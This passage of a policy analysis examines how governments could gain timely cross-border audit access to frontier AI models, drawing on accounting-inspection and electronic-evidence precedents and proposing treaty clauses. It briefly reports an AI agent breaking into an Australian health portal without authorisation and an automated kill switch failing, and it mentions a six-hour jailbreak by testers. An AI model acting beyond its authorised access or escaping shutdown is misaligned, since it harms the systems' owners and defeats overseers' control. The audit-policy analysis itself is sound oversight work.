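There is a strong case that governments use these laws to justify refusals they would make anyway. Nearly every restriction allows officials to make an exception, and Article 36 even mentions reciprocity. In Nuctech's case, the EU court saw no evidence that the company had asked for an exception. Both Chinese notices came during a trade dispute, and Geopolitechs quotes the Justice Ministry accusing the EU of protectionism in the same statement where it defended China's sovereignty over the data. The US has used similar discretion over its export controls,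 which Lutnick imposed and lifted within three weeks.

But officials' power to approve cooperation is not enough to let a company cooperate. An engineer who might go to prison will not act in the hope that approval comes later, especially when the law does not say who must give it. Mei notes that the EU and China have no data-sharing or judicial-assistance agreement designed for such requests, so a willing company has no established procedure to follow. Nuctech claims that it handed over information under duress, but it may have done so only because it feared a European fine more than the Chinese law, so its claim does not show that the law was harmless.

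The legal obstacles are easiest to see between allies, who have less political reason to refuse. If the Commission wanted to send AISI a developer's confidential test results, it would still have to satisfy Article 78 of the EU AI Act. If CAISI wanted user logs from Mistral, the GDPR would still apply even if France supported the audit. Officials can handle a single request through waivers and redaction, but regular audits would require the same negotiations each time, so an agreement between allies would remove a real obstacle.

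A new legal gateway between the United States and China would accomplish little unless both governments wanted to use it. As an easy test of whether they do, each could ask a developer to deposit a hash of one day's training log with an institute in the other country. The hash would raise almost no legal problems because the log can't be read from it, so if either government refused to share it, data protection could hardly be the reason.

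## How long cross-border access has taken, and why

Two governments willing to exchange a hash would still need time to arrange deeper access, and developers might release several new models in the meantime. A treaty could take years to negotiate. Supporters of home review promise an answer within 30 days, and supporters of market regulation point out that the EU's law is already in force.

These claims are easier to compare if we time three stages separately: negotiation, arrangement and review. During negotiation, governments agree on terms or pass a law that permits access. During arrangement, someone sets up a particular visit or test by getting permissions, clearing people and opening accounts. During review, auditors do the work and write it up. ENISA's wait for Mythos, for example, was part of arrangement, and the six hours that AISI's experts needed to jailbreak GPT-5.5 were part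 of a review.

### How American inspectors got to see Chinese audit papers

The closest precedent comes from accounting. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States, wherever those firms are based. If a Chinese company sells shares in New York, the PCAOB must be able to read its auditor's working papers, which contain the evidence behind the auditor's opinion on the accounts.

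China refused access for years. Its law required companies to keep business records from China in the country, and its secrecy laws limited foreigners' access to audit papers, according to the trade magazine The Accountant.

In May 2013 the PCAOB and Chinese regulators signed a memorandum on enforcement. Its terms were formally reciprocal, since each side could ask the other for audit documents to use in an investigation. It did not allow cross-border inspections, according to FM magazine's *Pact enables US, Chinese regulators to co-operate on enforcement* (2013). PCAOB (2013) called the memorandum an important step and hoped that an agreement on inspections would follow. About 47 firms in China were registered with the board at the time. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) could refuse to hand over papers containing "sensitive information" and decided case by case what counted,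 according to Mondaq's *Implementation of the MOU entered into between US PCAOB and Chinese regulators*.

The memorandum achieved little. The PCAOB later added a note to its announcement that Chinese cooperation had "not been sufficient" for it to get documents and testimony in time. In December 2016 it told accounting firms that they still had to produce complete papers whatever the Chinese authorities did, according to Banking Day's *Chinese wall stops regulators*. This left the firms in much the same position as Nuctech, with one government demanding what another forbade. In 2015 the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting firms had each paid $500,000 to settle an American case over withheld papers, but the PCAOB still could not inspect them.

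By December 2018, the obstacles affected the audits of 224 US-listed companies worth a combined $1.8 trillion, according to NASBA, the association of American state accountancy boards.

Congress then shifted the consequences of a refusal to the companies being audited. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 required the PCAOB to decide each year whether a foreign government was preventing full inspections. If the PCAOB found obstruction three years in a row, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to ban trading in the shares of companies that had used the uninspected auditors.

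In December 2021, the PCAOB made its first finding that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Chinese officials insisted on reviewing audit papers before the board saw them, according to its report, quoted in Flook (2021), *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*. The board had faced similar legal requirements elsewhere but had still reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities. By the time of the finding, 15 firms in China and Hong Kong had signed audit reports on 191 public companies in 13 months, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB says it can’t inspect firms in China, Hong Kong* (2021).

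In March 2022 the PCAOB opened three investigations and began requesting documents. It also announced that full access was "not negotiable", even for companies in sensitive industries (Thomson Reuters, *U.S. Regulator*, 2022). According to the law firm Orrick (2022), China's position softened in April. That month the CSRC began helping with the document requests and proposed dropping a rule that Chinese regulators should lead inspections on Chinese soil.

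The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the signing, it had three main terms:

- The PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Its inspectors could see complete audit papers and keep the information they needed.
- They could interview anyone who had worked on the audits.

China's regulator described the deal differently. It said the Americans would get documents through the Chinese authorities, and that Chinese officials would take part in interviews. Both descriptions could be accurate, since officials can pass on a file without removing anything from it, but the difference made a later dispute possible.

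PCAOB inspectors arrived in Hong Kong in September, and more than 30 staff worked there for nine weeks, according to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022). They examined KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC in Hong Kong. They deliberately chose kinds of audit that China had previously kept from them, including those of large state-owned companies. They began with five audits and added three more as they learned about the firms' other work, including one prompted by a firm's disclosure on the first day. The inspectors read thousands of unredacted pages. They also asked for copies at the middle and end of the visit to test whether China would let the documents leave, and received both batches on time.

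On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB decided that it had full access and withdrew its 2021 findings. The test was demanding, but China had a strong reason to cooperate for those nine weeks because it knew that about 200 companies could lose their US listings if it didn't pass. Later that month Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

The inspection reports came out on 10 May 2023. In seven of the eight audits, the inspectors found that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Such a failing does not prove that the audited company's accounts were false. PCAOB chair Erica Williams called the rates of these failings "unacceptable" (CPA Practice Advisor, 2023). Prentice and Price reported for Reuters that the two firms had 40% of the market for auditing US-listed companies from mainland China and Hong Kong, and that the results were in line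 with what the board usually finds. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three Chinese firms and four people a total of $7.9 million (PCAOB, *All International Updates*).

Inspections have continued. In December 2025 the PCAOB completed reports on another Hong Kong firm and another mainland firm, and it had no finding of obstruction in force, according to its *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. Its 2026 budget keeps inspections in China and Hong Kong "at current levels", although total spending falls 9.4% from the previous budget, according to its *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. Ho (2026) reported in *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January* that the PCAOB struck off a Hong Kong firm in July 2026 over six audits.

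American officials are less sure than they were in 2022 that the access is complete. In February 2026 SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). He wanted to know whether there was "robust access by competent auditors" (Bloomberg Tax, 2026, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*).

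More than nine years passed between the 2013 memorandum and the agreement on inspections. PCAOB staff then arrived in Hong Kong only about three weeks later. The on-site review took nine weeks, and the reports appeared about six months after that.

### What made China give way

The PCAOB's chair said at the time that Congress had created the leverage for access, and a later board statement credited the 2020 law with having "finally opened up" Chinese audits.

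The PCAOB has an interest in praising Congress, but the dates support its account. Nine years of polite talks had produced almost nothing. China began to change its position 16 months after the law passed and four months after the first finding of obstruction.

The law threatened a trading ban on companies such as Alibaba, whose success mattered to Beijing, whereas the 2015 fines had fallen on accountants, who could not change Chinese policy. It also required the SEC to impose the ban if the PCAOB found obstruction for long enough, so China could not bargain it away in a wider trade deal.

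China's weak economy in 2022 may also have helped, because it made foreign capital more valuable. The planned delisting of some of the most sensitive companies may have helped too. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, said they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The inspectors could still examine past audits of state-owned companies, but China would have fewer such audits to open in future. AI developers can similarly avoid inspection if they keep a model off the market.

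In this episode, at least, the legal bars on sharing records were a smaller obstacle than they had seemed. Chinese officials had cited secrecy law for years, then found a way to release complete papers within months of deciding to do so.

### Whether AI offers similar leverage

Europe's power to restrict a model is the nearest equivalent to the trading ban. However, the Commission can choose whether to use that power, which gives the US government a reason to lobby against its use. Delisting would have hurt American shareholders, much as restricting a model would hurt European users, but Congress had accepted that harm in advance.

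The United States has more control over chips than over the market for Chinese models. It could license advanced chips only for data centres that admitted inspectors, and stop further sales if a site shut them out. This would be weaker than the threat of delisting, because a company needs its stock exchange every trading day, while a data centre can keep using the chips it already has. China might also prefer to rely on its own chips.

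Chips would give the United States much better leverage over a third country that hosts data centres for American companies, because such a country usually has no chip supply of its own and also wants the next generation. The European Commission lacks this leverage and might need American help to get its auditors into those data centres.

Even strong leverage may not be enough to get access to a model's weights. Audit papers cover a past financial year, and the PCAOB could take copies back to the United States. No developer would let a foreign inspector take copies of its weights, and its home government would probably forbid it. The accounting agreement is therefore a better precedent for access to training records and staff interviews than for white-box access.

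### Police requests for electronic evidence

Police face a similar problem when a suspect's messages are on a foreign company's servers. Traditionally, a British detective who wanted emails from an American provider had to send a request through the British government to the US Justice Department. Lawyers there checked the request and took it to a judge, who could order the company to produce the emails. The emails then travelled back through the same offices.

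In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama put the average time for such requests to the United States at about ten months. The British government said in 2019 that they could take six months to two years.

The US CLOUD Act of March 2018 allows a faster method. The United States can sign an agreement with another government, after which each country's authorities may send certain orders directly to companies in the other. The agreement removes the legal bar that would otherwise stop a company from answering, so the company's home government doesn't have to approve each request.

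Britain signed the first such agreement on 3 October 2019, and it entered into force exactly three years later. Talks had become public by early 2016, so the process took more than six and a half years. Congress had 180 days to object, which explains only a small part of the wait after signature. Australia had to change its own law before its agreement could take effect. It announced talks in October 2019, signed on 15 December 2021 and had a working agreement on 31 January 2024.

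The EU and the United States also opened talks in September 2019. They paused while the EU settled its internal rules on electronic evidence, and resumed in March 2023. Canada's talks began in March 2022. Neither set of talks had produced a signed agreement by mid-2025.

British authorities used the agreement heavily once it was in force. The US Justice Department told Congress in November 2024 that Britain had sent more than 20,000 orders to American companies in about two years, while the United States had sent 63 to British ones. The terms are reciprocal, but most of the big providers are American. Use of an AI agreement would probably be just as lopsided.

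Nearly all the British orders were for live interception of messages, which the older treaty process generally could not provide. The agreement mainly made this interception possible, so these numbers are not evidence that 20,000 requests became faster. It would not help an AI auditor directly, since it covers only investigations of serious crime.

### The delays beside the pace of AI

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single capabilities index. In 2026, it found that a model leads this index for a median of about seven weeks before another overtakes it. The table divides each delay by seven weeks to estimate how many times a new model might take the lead during that delay. This is only a rough guide, because some models lead for much longer than the median.

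| Case | Clock | Time taken | Seven-week periods | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese audit papers: 2013 memorandum to 2022 agreement | Negotiation | 9 years 3 months | 69 | Home-state permission; disputes over scope |
| Chinese audit papers: agreement to first inspections | Arrangement | About 3 weeks | Less than 1 | Little delay |
| Chinese audit papers: first inspections to published reports | Review | About 8 months | 5 | The work itself |
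| US-EU drug inspections: first deal to recognition of the last country | Negotiation | 20 years 7 months | 154 | Disputes over scope; vetting of inspectorates |
| EU AI Act: proposal to enforcement against model developers | Negotiation | 5 years 3 months | 39 | No legal basis |
| US-UK evidence agreement: signature to entry into force | Negotiation | 3 years | 22 | No legal basis until both sides had finished their approvals |
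| US-Australia evidence agreement: signature to entry into force | Negotiation | 2 years 1 month | 16 | No legal basis until both sides had finished their approvals |
| Older treaty request for evidence in the United States | Arrangement | About 10 months on average | 6 | Home-state permission |
| ENISA and Mythos 5: confirmed offer to confirmed testing | Arrangement | 101 days | 2 | Disputes over scope and security set-up; home-state permission for 18 days |
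| ENISA and GPT-6 Astra: release to testing | Arrangement | About a week | Less than 1 | Little delay |
| AISI's interrupted early access: report of the request to report of its reversal | Arrangement | 17 days | Less than 1 | Home-state permission |
| METR at Anthropic: promise of embedded evaluators to start of work | Arrangement | About a month | Less than 1 | Probably security set-up and vetting of staff |
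| European Commission's first compulsory model evaluation | Arrangement | None publicly begun after 4 months | More than 2 | Not disclosed; possibly lack of testers |

Years-long delays come from negotiation. Once a government or company has agreed in principle, access has usually followed within weeks or months, and the slow cases involve permission or terms more often than technology. METR got nearly the same access as an Anthropic employee in about a month, but that access didn't cross a border. ENISA waited three times as long for access to Anthropic's model, though it was probably asking for less.

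The causes in the last column are partly guesswork. Anthropic and the Commission have not published a day-by-day account of their talks, and no one has explained why the Commission has not used its power to evaluate a model. The dates also depend on when events became public. For example, the White House may have made its request about AISI well before Politico heard of it.

There are also too few cases to calculate a typical delay, and they are not a random sample. Journalists write about access when it goes wrong, so there is no public record when a British tester receives an account the same afternoon. Failed requests may stay secret too. The table includes the older precedents because they are well documented and resemble the AI problem in some way. Choosing different treaties could have made negotiation look faster or slower.

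### What seven weeks means for an auditor

Companies may use a model for a year or more, even after a better one comes out, and people can keep an open-weight model for as long as they like. A late audit can therefore still protect users. It can also establish facts about the past, such as whether a developer skipped a test it had promised to run. The PCAOB's inspectors reviewed finished audits, and their findings were useful even though they arrived months later.

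Speed matters most when a government has to decide something before release. If a foreign institute with no standing arrangement waited as long as ENISA did, it would spend 101 days getting access to a model. It would then need the EU code's 20 working days for the tests and perhaps another five working days to write the report, for a total of 136 calendar days, or more than 19 weeks. The lead could have changed two or three times by then.

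With a standing agreement, the institute might confirm the names of already cleared testers in two working days and open their accounts in another three. With the same tests and report, the total would be 30 working days, or six weeks. That is one week less than the median, if nothing goes wrong.

Doing the reviews one after the other could still upset the timetable. If the American government took its full 30 days before the foreign institute began, the total would rise to 72 days. The two reviews would have to run at the same time, or the developer would have to hand over the model much earlier than the executive order provides for.

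### What a standing agreement could speed up

Governments could deal with several of the causes in the table before anyone requests access to a particular model. They could create the legal basis once, clear a list of testers each year, and build a secure room or remote system that any of those testers could use. The home state could issue an export licence for the whole list. Governments could also settle the usual arguments about scope in advance, as the PCAOB did when it obtained the right to choose its own cases and to add more during the visit.

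Even with a faster procedure, a government could still stop access. China could close its audit papers again, and Washington could cancel a tester's licence during an emergency or a trade dispute. At best, an agreement can make such a decision visible and attach a penalty to it. The American law on audit papers requires the PCAOB to consider every year whether it still has full access, and a trading ban follows if access fails for two years running. A yearly check would be too slow for AI, because the lead could change hands seven times between checks.

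Governments also cannot settle every question of scope in advance. A new kind of agent may produce records that nobody thought to list, and a developer may honestly believe that a new method of looking inside the model would expose too much. Even if the parties agree beforehand on who decides such disputes and how quickly, each dispute will still have to be decided as it arises.

An agreement also would not shorten the review itself by much. Auditors could save some time by preparing their tools beforehand, but they would still have to design tests for the new model, read the results and follow up on anything strange.

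The delay caused by a shortage of testers may be the hardest to remove. The PCAOB needed more than 30 people for nine weeks to examine eight audits at two firms, while the EU's AI Office has about 40 people working on AI safety. The PCAOB plans to spend $362 million in 2026, about 36 times the budget of the American AI testing centre. Lamoreaux (2016), cited in an SEC statement, found that foreign firms' audits were better where the PCAOB could inspect them. Governments that want a similar benefit from AI audits will have to hire and train inspectors, and they could start before they sign an access agreement.

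## What a reciprocal access agreement would have to say

Britain has signed several agreements with other governments on testing AI, but the published terms give auditors no right of access. Under their 2024 memorandum, the British and American institutes "intend to" exchange information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", so the memorandum does not override a law or contract that blocks disclosure, according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* states that the two institutes would also "share model access", but the government's summary of the memorandum lists no such promise. When the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI, Britain had no published clause to invoke. Its newer memorandum with Australia covers shared expertise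 and joint research, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

The US-UK agreement on electronic evidence is a better model for drafting. Its full text is in the US Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom*. Each government issues orders under its own law, so the agreement creates no new power to demand data.

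The European Commission could work this way because the AI Act already lets it demand access, but AISI has no such legal power. For AISI to gain access, either the agreement would have to oblige the US government to make American developers cooperate, or the UK Parliament would have to give AISI the power to demand it.

### Five developers on one side and none on the other

Suppose country A hosts five frontier developers and country B hosts none. If each developer releases two covered models a year, identical rights give B's auditors ten models a year to examine and A's auditors none. A also has to process all the access requests. The American office that handles foreign requests for evidence could not keep up once people worldwide were using American internet services, according to CSIS's *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements*.

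The evidence agreement is just as uneven, since Britain sends nearly all the requests. Salgado (2025), in *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement*, explains that Congress wanted other benefits from such agreements, including less work for American officials and fewer foreign surveillance laws aimed at American companies. By his account, Congress got neither: Britain kept using the old treaty channel at the same rate and pressed Apple to weaken the encryption of iPhone backups. A's negotiators should therefore want B's obligations written into the agreement.

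Britain can offer testing skill. AISI is much better funded than its American counterpart, CAISSI, which has lost staff, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). American officials would get a second opinion on American models at British expense. However, AISI already tests models such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Washington may therefore see no reason to sign a reciprocal agreement for a benefit it already has.

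Other countries can offer access to data centres on their soil. In November 2026 Britain and Norway agreed to explore commercial hosting of computing capacity and closer work on AI testing, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Tseng (2026) reports in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* that Washington issued a rule the same month to stop companies based in China from accessing advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. American officials would struggle to check compliance without the host country's help, so access to those data centres would be valuable to Washington.

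The main thing Europe can offer is access to its customers. At the G7 summit in June, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the EU was "becoming a leading market for the adoption of industrial AI", according to The National. A regulator could promise to decide on a model by a fixed date, though it cannot promise approval.

B could also accept A's reviews on routine questions, which would save developers work and give them a reason to support the agreement. Six American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. B might be able to accept those auditors' reports, though nobody can judge that yet. Threat information is harder to trade. A warning about an attack on A's developers could be worth more than any inspection, but an ally would probably share it even without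 an agreement.

Entry to data centres looks like the best thing for B to offer, because A would lose it by leaving the agreement. The agreement could require both sides to open whatever lies on their territory, and add a yearly schedule for the side with less to open. For example, B might promise four tests of A's choosing and two data-centre visits, while A might cap deep audits at two per developer. The evidence agreement is a precedent for unequal duties, since it requires only Britain to adopt special procedures that limit what it keeps about the other country's people.

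### The main choices

The table gives a narrow and a broad version of each clause. Its entries for likely supporters are judgements based on what each group has said or done so far.

| Clause | Narrow version | Likely supporters | Broad version | Likely supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Memorandum between institutes | The White House | Binding agreement, with new laws where needed | Allies that lost access in 2026 |
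| Systems covered | Models the home state selects | Home governments | All models above a published threshold, including those used only inside the company | Market regulators |
| What auditors see | The model's answers | Developers | Records, staff and model internals under secure conditions | Auditors; market regulators |
| Who may audit | Officials with security clearance | Security agencies | Approved private auditors as well | Countries with few testers |
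| Missed deadline | The request lapses | Developers | Government permission counts as granted | Reviewing states |
| Effect of findings | Advice only | Governments that want a free hand | The other side accepts them in place of its own review | Developers facing repeated audits |
| Onward sharing | Only with consent | Home governments | Free among members | Countries with few testers |
| Exit | One month's notice | Home governments | Fixed term with no early exit | Reviewing states |

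### Which systems and records it covers

If the home state alone decides which models the agreement covers, it can exclude the most worrying ones. A classified threshold like the one in Trump's executive order has the same problem, because an ally cannot tell whether a model has crossed it.

The parties could instead publish a computing threshold above which models are covered, and add a parity rule that any model one government tests before release must also go to the other's testers. Both governments' testers would get the same version, including any with reduced safeguards. Either party could also nominate a model that met neither criterion. If the home state objected, a joint committee would have five working days to decide. If the vote tied, the nominating party could query the model but would get no deeper access.

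The agreement would have to explicitly include training runs and models that a company uses only internally, because a rule limited to products on sale would cover neither.

A developer might move its records to a country outside the agreement. The evidence agreement deals with this by covering data that a company possesses or controls, wherever the data are stored. It also lets the requesting side ask a company to attest that records are authentic or that none exist. An AI agreement could copy both rules and also require developers to list where they store each kind of training record and to give 30 days' notice before moving any of these records abroad.

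These rules would catch most evasion by companies, since a developer that needs its logs to fix its own models will rarely give up control of those logs. The rules would not help if the new host state forbade disclosure. In that case, the parties could treat the records as withheld, and the auditors would report every claim that depended on those records as unverified.

### Who may audit, and what happens when nobody answers

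Each side could propose a list of auditors every year, and the other would have 20 working days to object to anyone on it. Objections on security grounds are hard to test, because the evidence is often secret. A government could misuse them to remove the best experts, so the agreement could let each side reject one person in five without explanation and require reasons for any further rejections.

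Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe a waiting period when they move from AI companies to audit work or the reverse. A long wait would exclude many of the few people who can do the job. Governments could instead let a former OpenAI employee audit Anthropic immediately and require a wait only for audits of OpenAI.

Under the evidence agreement, one office in each country checks every order and certifies that it complies. A company that objects goes first to the requesting country's office and then to its own country's, which can decide that the agreement does not apply. This procedure is fair, but neither office has a deadline for answering, and for an unreleased model, seven weeks without an answer would amount to a refusal.

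An AI agreement should therefore set a deadline for each step and state what happens if it is missed. If a government doesn't answer in time, the agreement can treat its permission as granted. That wouldn't work for a developer, because reviewers would still need the company to give them an account on its server. Instead, the home state would have to fine the company, or the reviewing state could announce that it had asked for access and not received it. Governments would probably accept announcements more readily than fines, and a developer about to launch a product might fear an announcement more.

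### Permissions granted in advance

The standing export licence should state which kinds of access it covers and remain valid for as long as the yearly list of auditors does. The data-law waivers and the audit exceptions in suppliers' contracts should be in place before the first request.

Companies also have to trust that these permissions will protect them. Salgado reports that some British providers hesitated to answer American requests because they feared liability under data-protection law, even though the agreement was meant to remove that worry. The US Justice Department complained that Britain had done little to tell the providers they could comply. AI regulators could avoid this problem by publishing guidance before the first request and shielding companies that follow it from penalties.

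### What the other side may do with the findings

The evidence agreement lets each country protect its "essential interests". For example, American prosecutors need Britain's permission before they use British data in a death-penalty case. In an AI agreement, the United States would probably want to stop the EU from using an American developer's training records in a copyright or competition case. The EU could accept that if it could still use the records to restrict a dangerous model.

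*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) offers a workable starting point for onward sharing. The two institutes would by default share evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of incidents with the international network of institutes. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods and, once a model was public, its pre-release results. They would not share unreleased results, model access or reports of cyberattacks on developers with the network, though they might share some of these with a trusted ally.

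The agreement needs a deadline for case-by-case decisions. According to Salgado, the British authority that approves onward sharing under the evidence agreement has been slow to answer American requests. Five working days would be reasonable for a test result on a model that anyone can already use.

Few governments would let a foreign auditor decide whether a product may launch. But governments could agree to accept each other's factual findings, as drug regulators do, and draw their own conclusions. If an auditor reported a serious danger, the home state would have to reply in writing within ten working days. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. In some cases, they would give regulators the full report and the public a redacted one.

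### Access after an incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed this on 23 September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Australia has no frontier developer, so it may have little use for yearly audits but a strong interest in finding out what happened in the June incident.

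A clause for urgent cases should first require the developer to preserve its records. In letters attached to the evidence agreement, the two governments describe 90-day holds that they can extend once for another 90 days. A 90-day hold starting on the day of the Medicare break-in would have expired before Albanese's announcement, unless the break-in happened in the last few days of June. The duty to keep records should therefore start when the developer discovers the incident and continue until the affected country has had time to ask for them.

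The developer could have 24 hours to warn the affected government and 72 hours to provide a timeline and the agent's logs. Two investigators from the standing list could then enter within five days. Letting them in sooner might hinder engineers who are still trying to stop the model. Fladgate reports that on 20 September an automated kill switch failed and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

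Reciprocity is easier for investigations of cross-border intrusions by AI agents than for anything else in the agreement. The developer has the agent's logs, and the victim has the logs of the system the agent entered. Investigators need both to work out what the agent did, so each country has something to exchange even if only one hosts any developers.

### Suspension and exit

No clause can stop a government from cutting off access as abruptly as Washington did in June, but the drafters can limit what a suspension covers and how long it lasts.

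The evidence agreement would be a poor model for this part. Either government can send a notice suspending its use for "an identified category" of requests, for as long as that government chooses. The two governments may not take a dispute to a court or any third party. The same wording in an AI agreement would allow the United States to exclude all models with advanced hacking abilities, which are the ones its allies most want to test.

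A stricter clause could make a suspension expire after 14 days unless a minister renewed it with written reasons. Audits already under way would continue through queries to the model, and the developer would preserve all the records the auditors had requested. B could suspend an equal part of its own contribution, such as American visits to its data centres. These terms might discourage a government from suspending access to win a trade dispute, but they would not stop one that believed it faced an emergency.

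The home state will want protection as well. Salgado proposes that a party be able to suspend an evidence agreement immediately over certain new surveillance laws. In an AI agreement, A could reserve the right to do the same if B passed a law forcing developers to weaken their security.

Either country can leave the evidence agreement with one month's notice, which is less time than a deep audit takes. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends four months for a treaty that caps the computing used in training, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Four months would also give a project like Apollo Research's at OpenAI time to finish, though Finke's reason does not apply to audits. Most of the 86 agreements in a study he cites require even longer notice.

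The agreement would need an exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that lacks one unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Few governments would give up the freedom to leave an agreement about a technology that changes so quickly. A five-year term with four months' notice is about as much as they are likely to accept.

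### A hypothetical request, from start to finish

Suppose AISI wants to check whether a Californian developer tested a new model properly. It asks for the model, the internal test results, and a sample of logs from staff use. It also wants the chip-use records from the data centre in Norway where the developer trained the model.

All durations in the table are assumptions, in calendar days. The 30 days for the American review is the maximum the executive order provides for before release.

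| Step | Without an agreement | With one | Clause that removes the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree what the request covers | 21 | 3 | Published scope; one contact office |
| Give the US government its first look | 30 | 5 | Fixed head start, then parallel reviews |
| Get an export licence | 45 | 0 | Standing licence |
| Clear the auditors | 30, during the licence wait | 0 | Yearly list |
| Settle privacy and contract questions | 20, during the licence wait | 0 | Advance waivers |
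| Open accounts and prepare a secure room | 14 | 3 | Facilities kept ready |
| Do the audit | 28 | 28 | None |
| Let the developer check the report | 21 | 7 | Deadline for corrections and redactions |
| Total | 159 | 46 | |

The agreement saves 113 days, and 45 of them come from the three permissions in the middle of the table. All three are needed to save the full 45 days. If Washington granted only the standing licence, AISI would still wait 30 days for its auditors to be cleared, so the licence would save only 15 days. If the yearly list were added, the privacy questions would still take 20 days.

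Even 46 days is longer than the 30 days the American government may have the model before release. AISI and the developer could shorten the total to 40 days by settling the scope and preparing the accounts before the model was ready. The final report would still arrive ten days after launch unless the developer handed over the model earlier.

If officials close that gap by giving auditors less time, a fixed deadline could produce a shallow audit, and a developer could send the important files in the last week. The time limit should therefore pause whenever the developer is late, and auditors should be able to claim one 20-day extension if they find something unexpected. They could also publish an interim report at launch listing what they had not yet checked. Developers would reasonably want an end date, because an audit that could continue indefinitely would be close to a veto.

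The Norwegian chip-use records are missing from the table because AISI could not demand the operator's own copies unless Norway joined the agreement.

### Two countries, a small club or an open treaty

| Form | Speed | Coverage | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two countries | Fastest to negotiate, though new laws may take years | Developers and sites in both; nothing elsewhere | Weak, because either can end it alone |
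| Small club of allies | Slower, since each member adds demands | Could include developers, data-centre hosts and skilled testers | Survives most departures, but not that of the United States |
| Open treaty | Slowest | Could include China, probably with shallow access | Harder to leave without embarrassment, but easy to ignore if it is vague |

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) calls bilateral agreements the "responsive layer" of AI safety governance. They do not scale well, as the slow progress on evidence agreements suggests. Ten countries would need 45 agreements to cover every pair.

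Ten countries have already formed a group for a related purpose. On 15 November the United States, Britain, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting AI supply chains and infrastructure. The group includes countries with developers, testers and room for large data centres. One of its five proposed working groups would deal with AI security, so it could draft terms for auditors. But Tseng reports that the signers stressed protecting technology from "undue access". They would need to agree that a cleared auditor's access is not undue. Canada, Norway and the EU did not sign, and China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings".

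British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a wider plan, the Manchester Compact, which would call for incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). He hopes to get it agreed at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. A Politico analysis, relayed in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, found that few people knew what form it would take. He would need both Washington and Beijing to approve it. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official had already said the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies.

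The compact might still produce a common duty to report incidents, which would help a country like Australia, but it is unlikely to give auditors access to training records. For that access, Britain and the United States could sign an agreement first and let other countries join on the same terms. A country that hosts data centres could sign only the part about sites and operators' records. Norway, which has no developers to audit, might find this easier than accepting the whole audit system.
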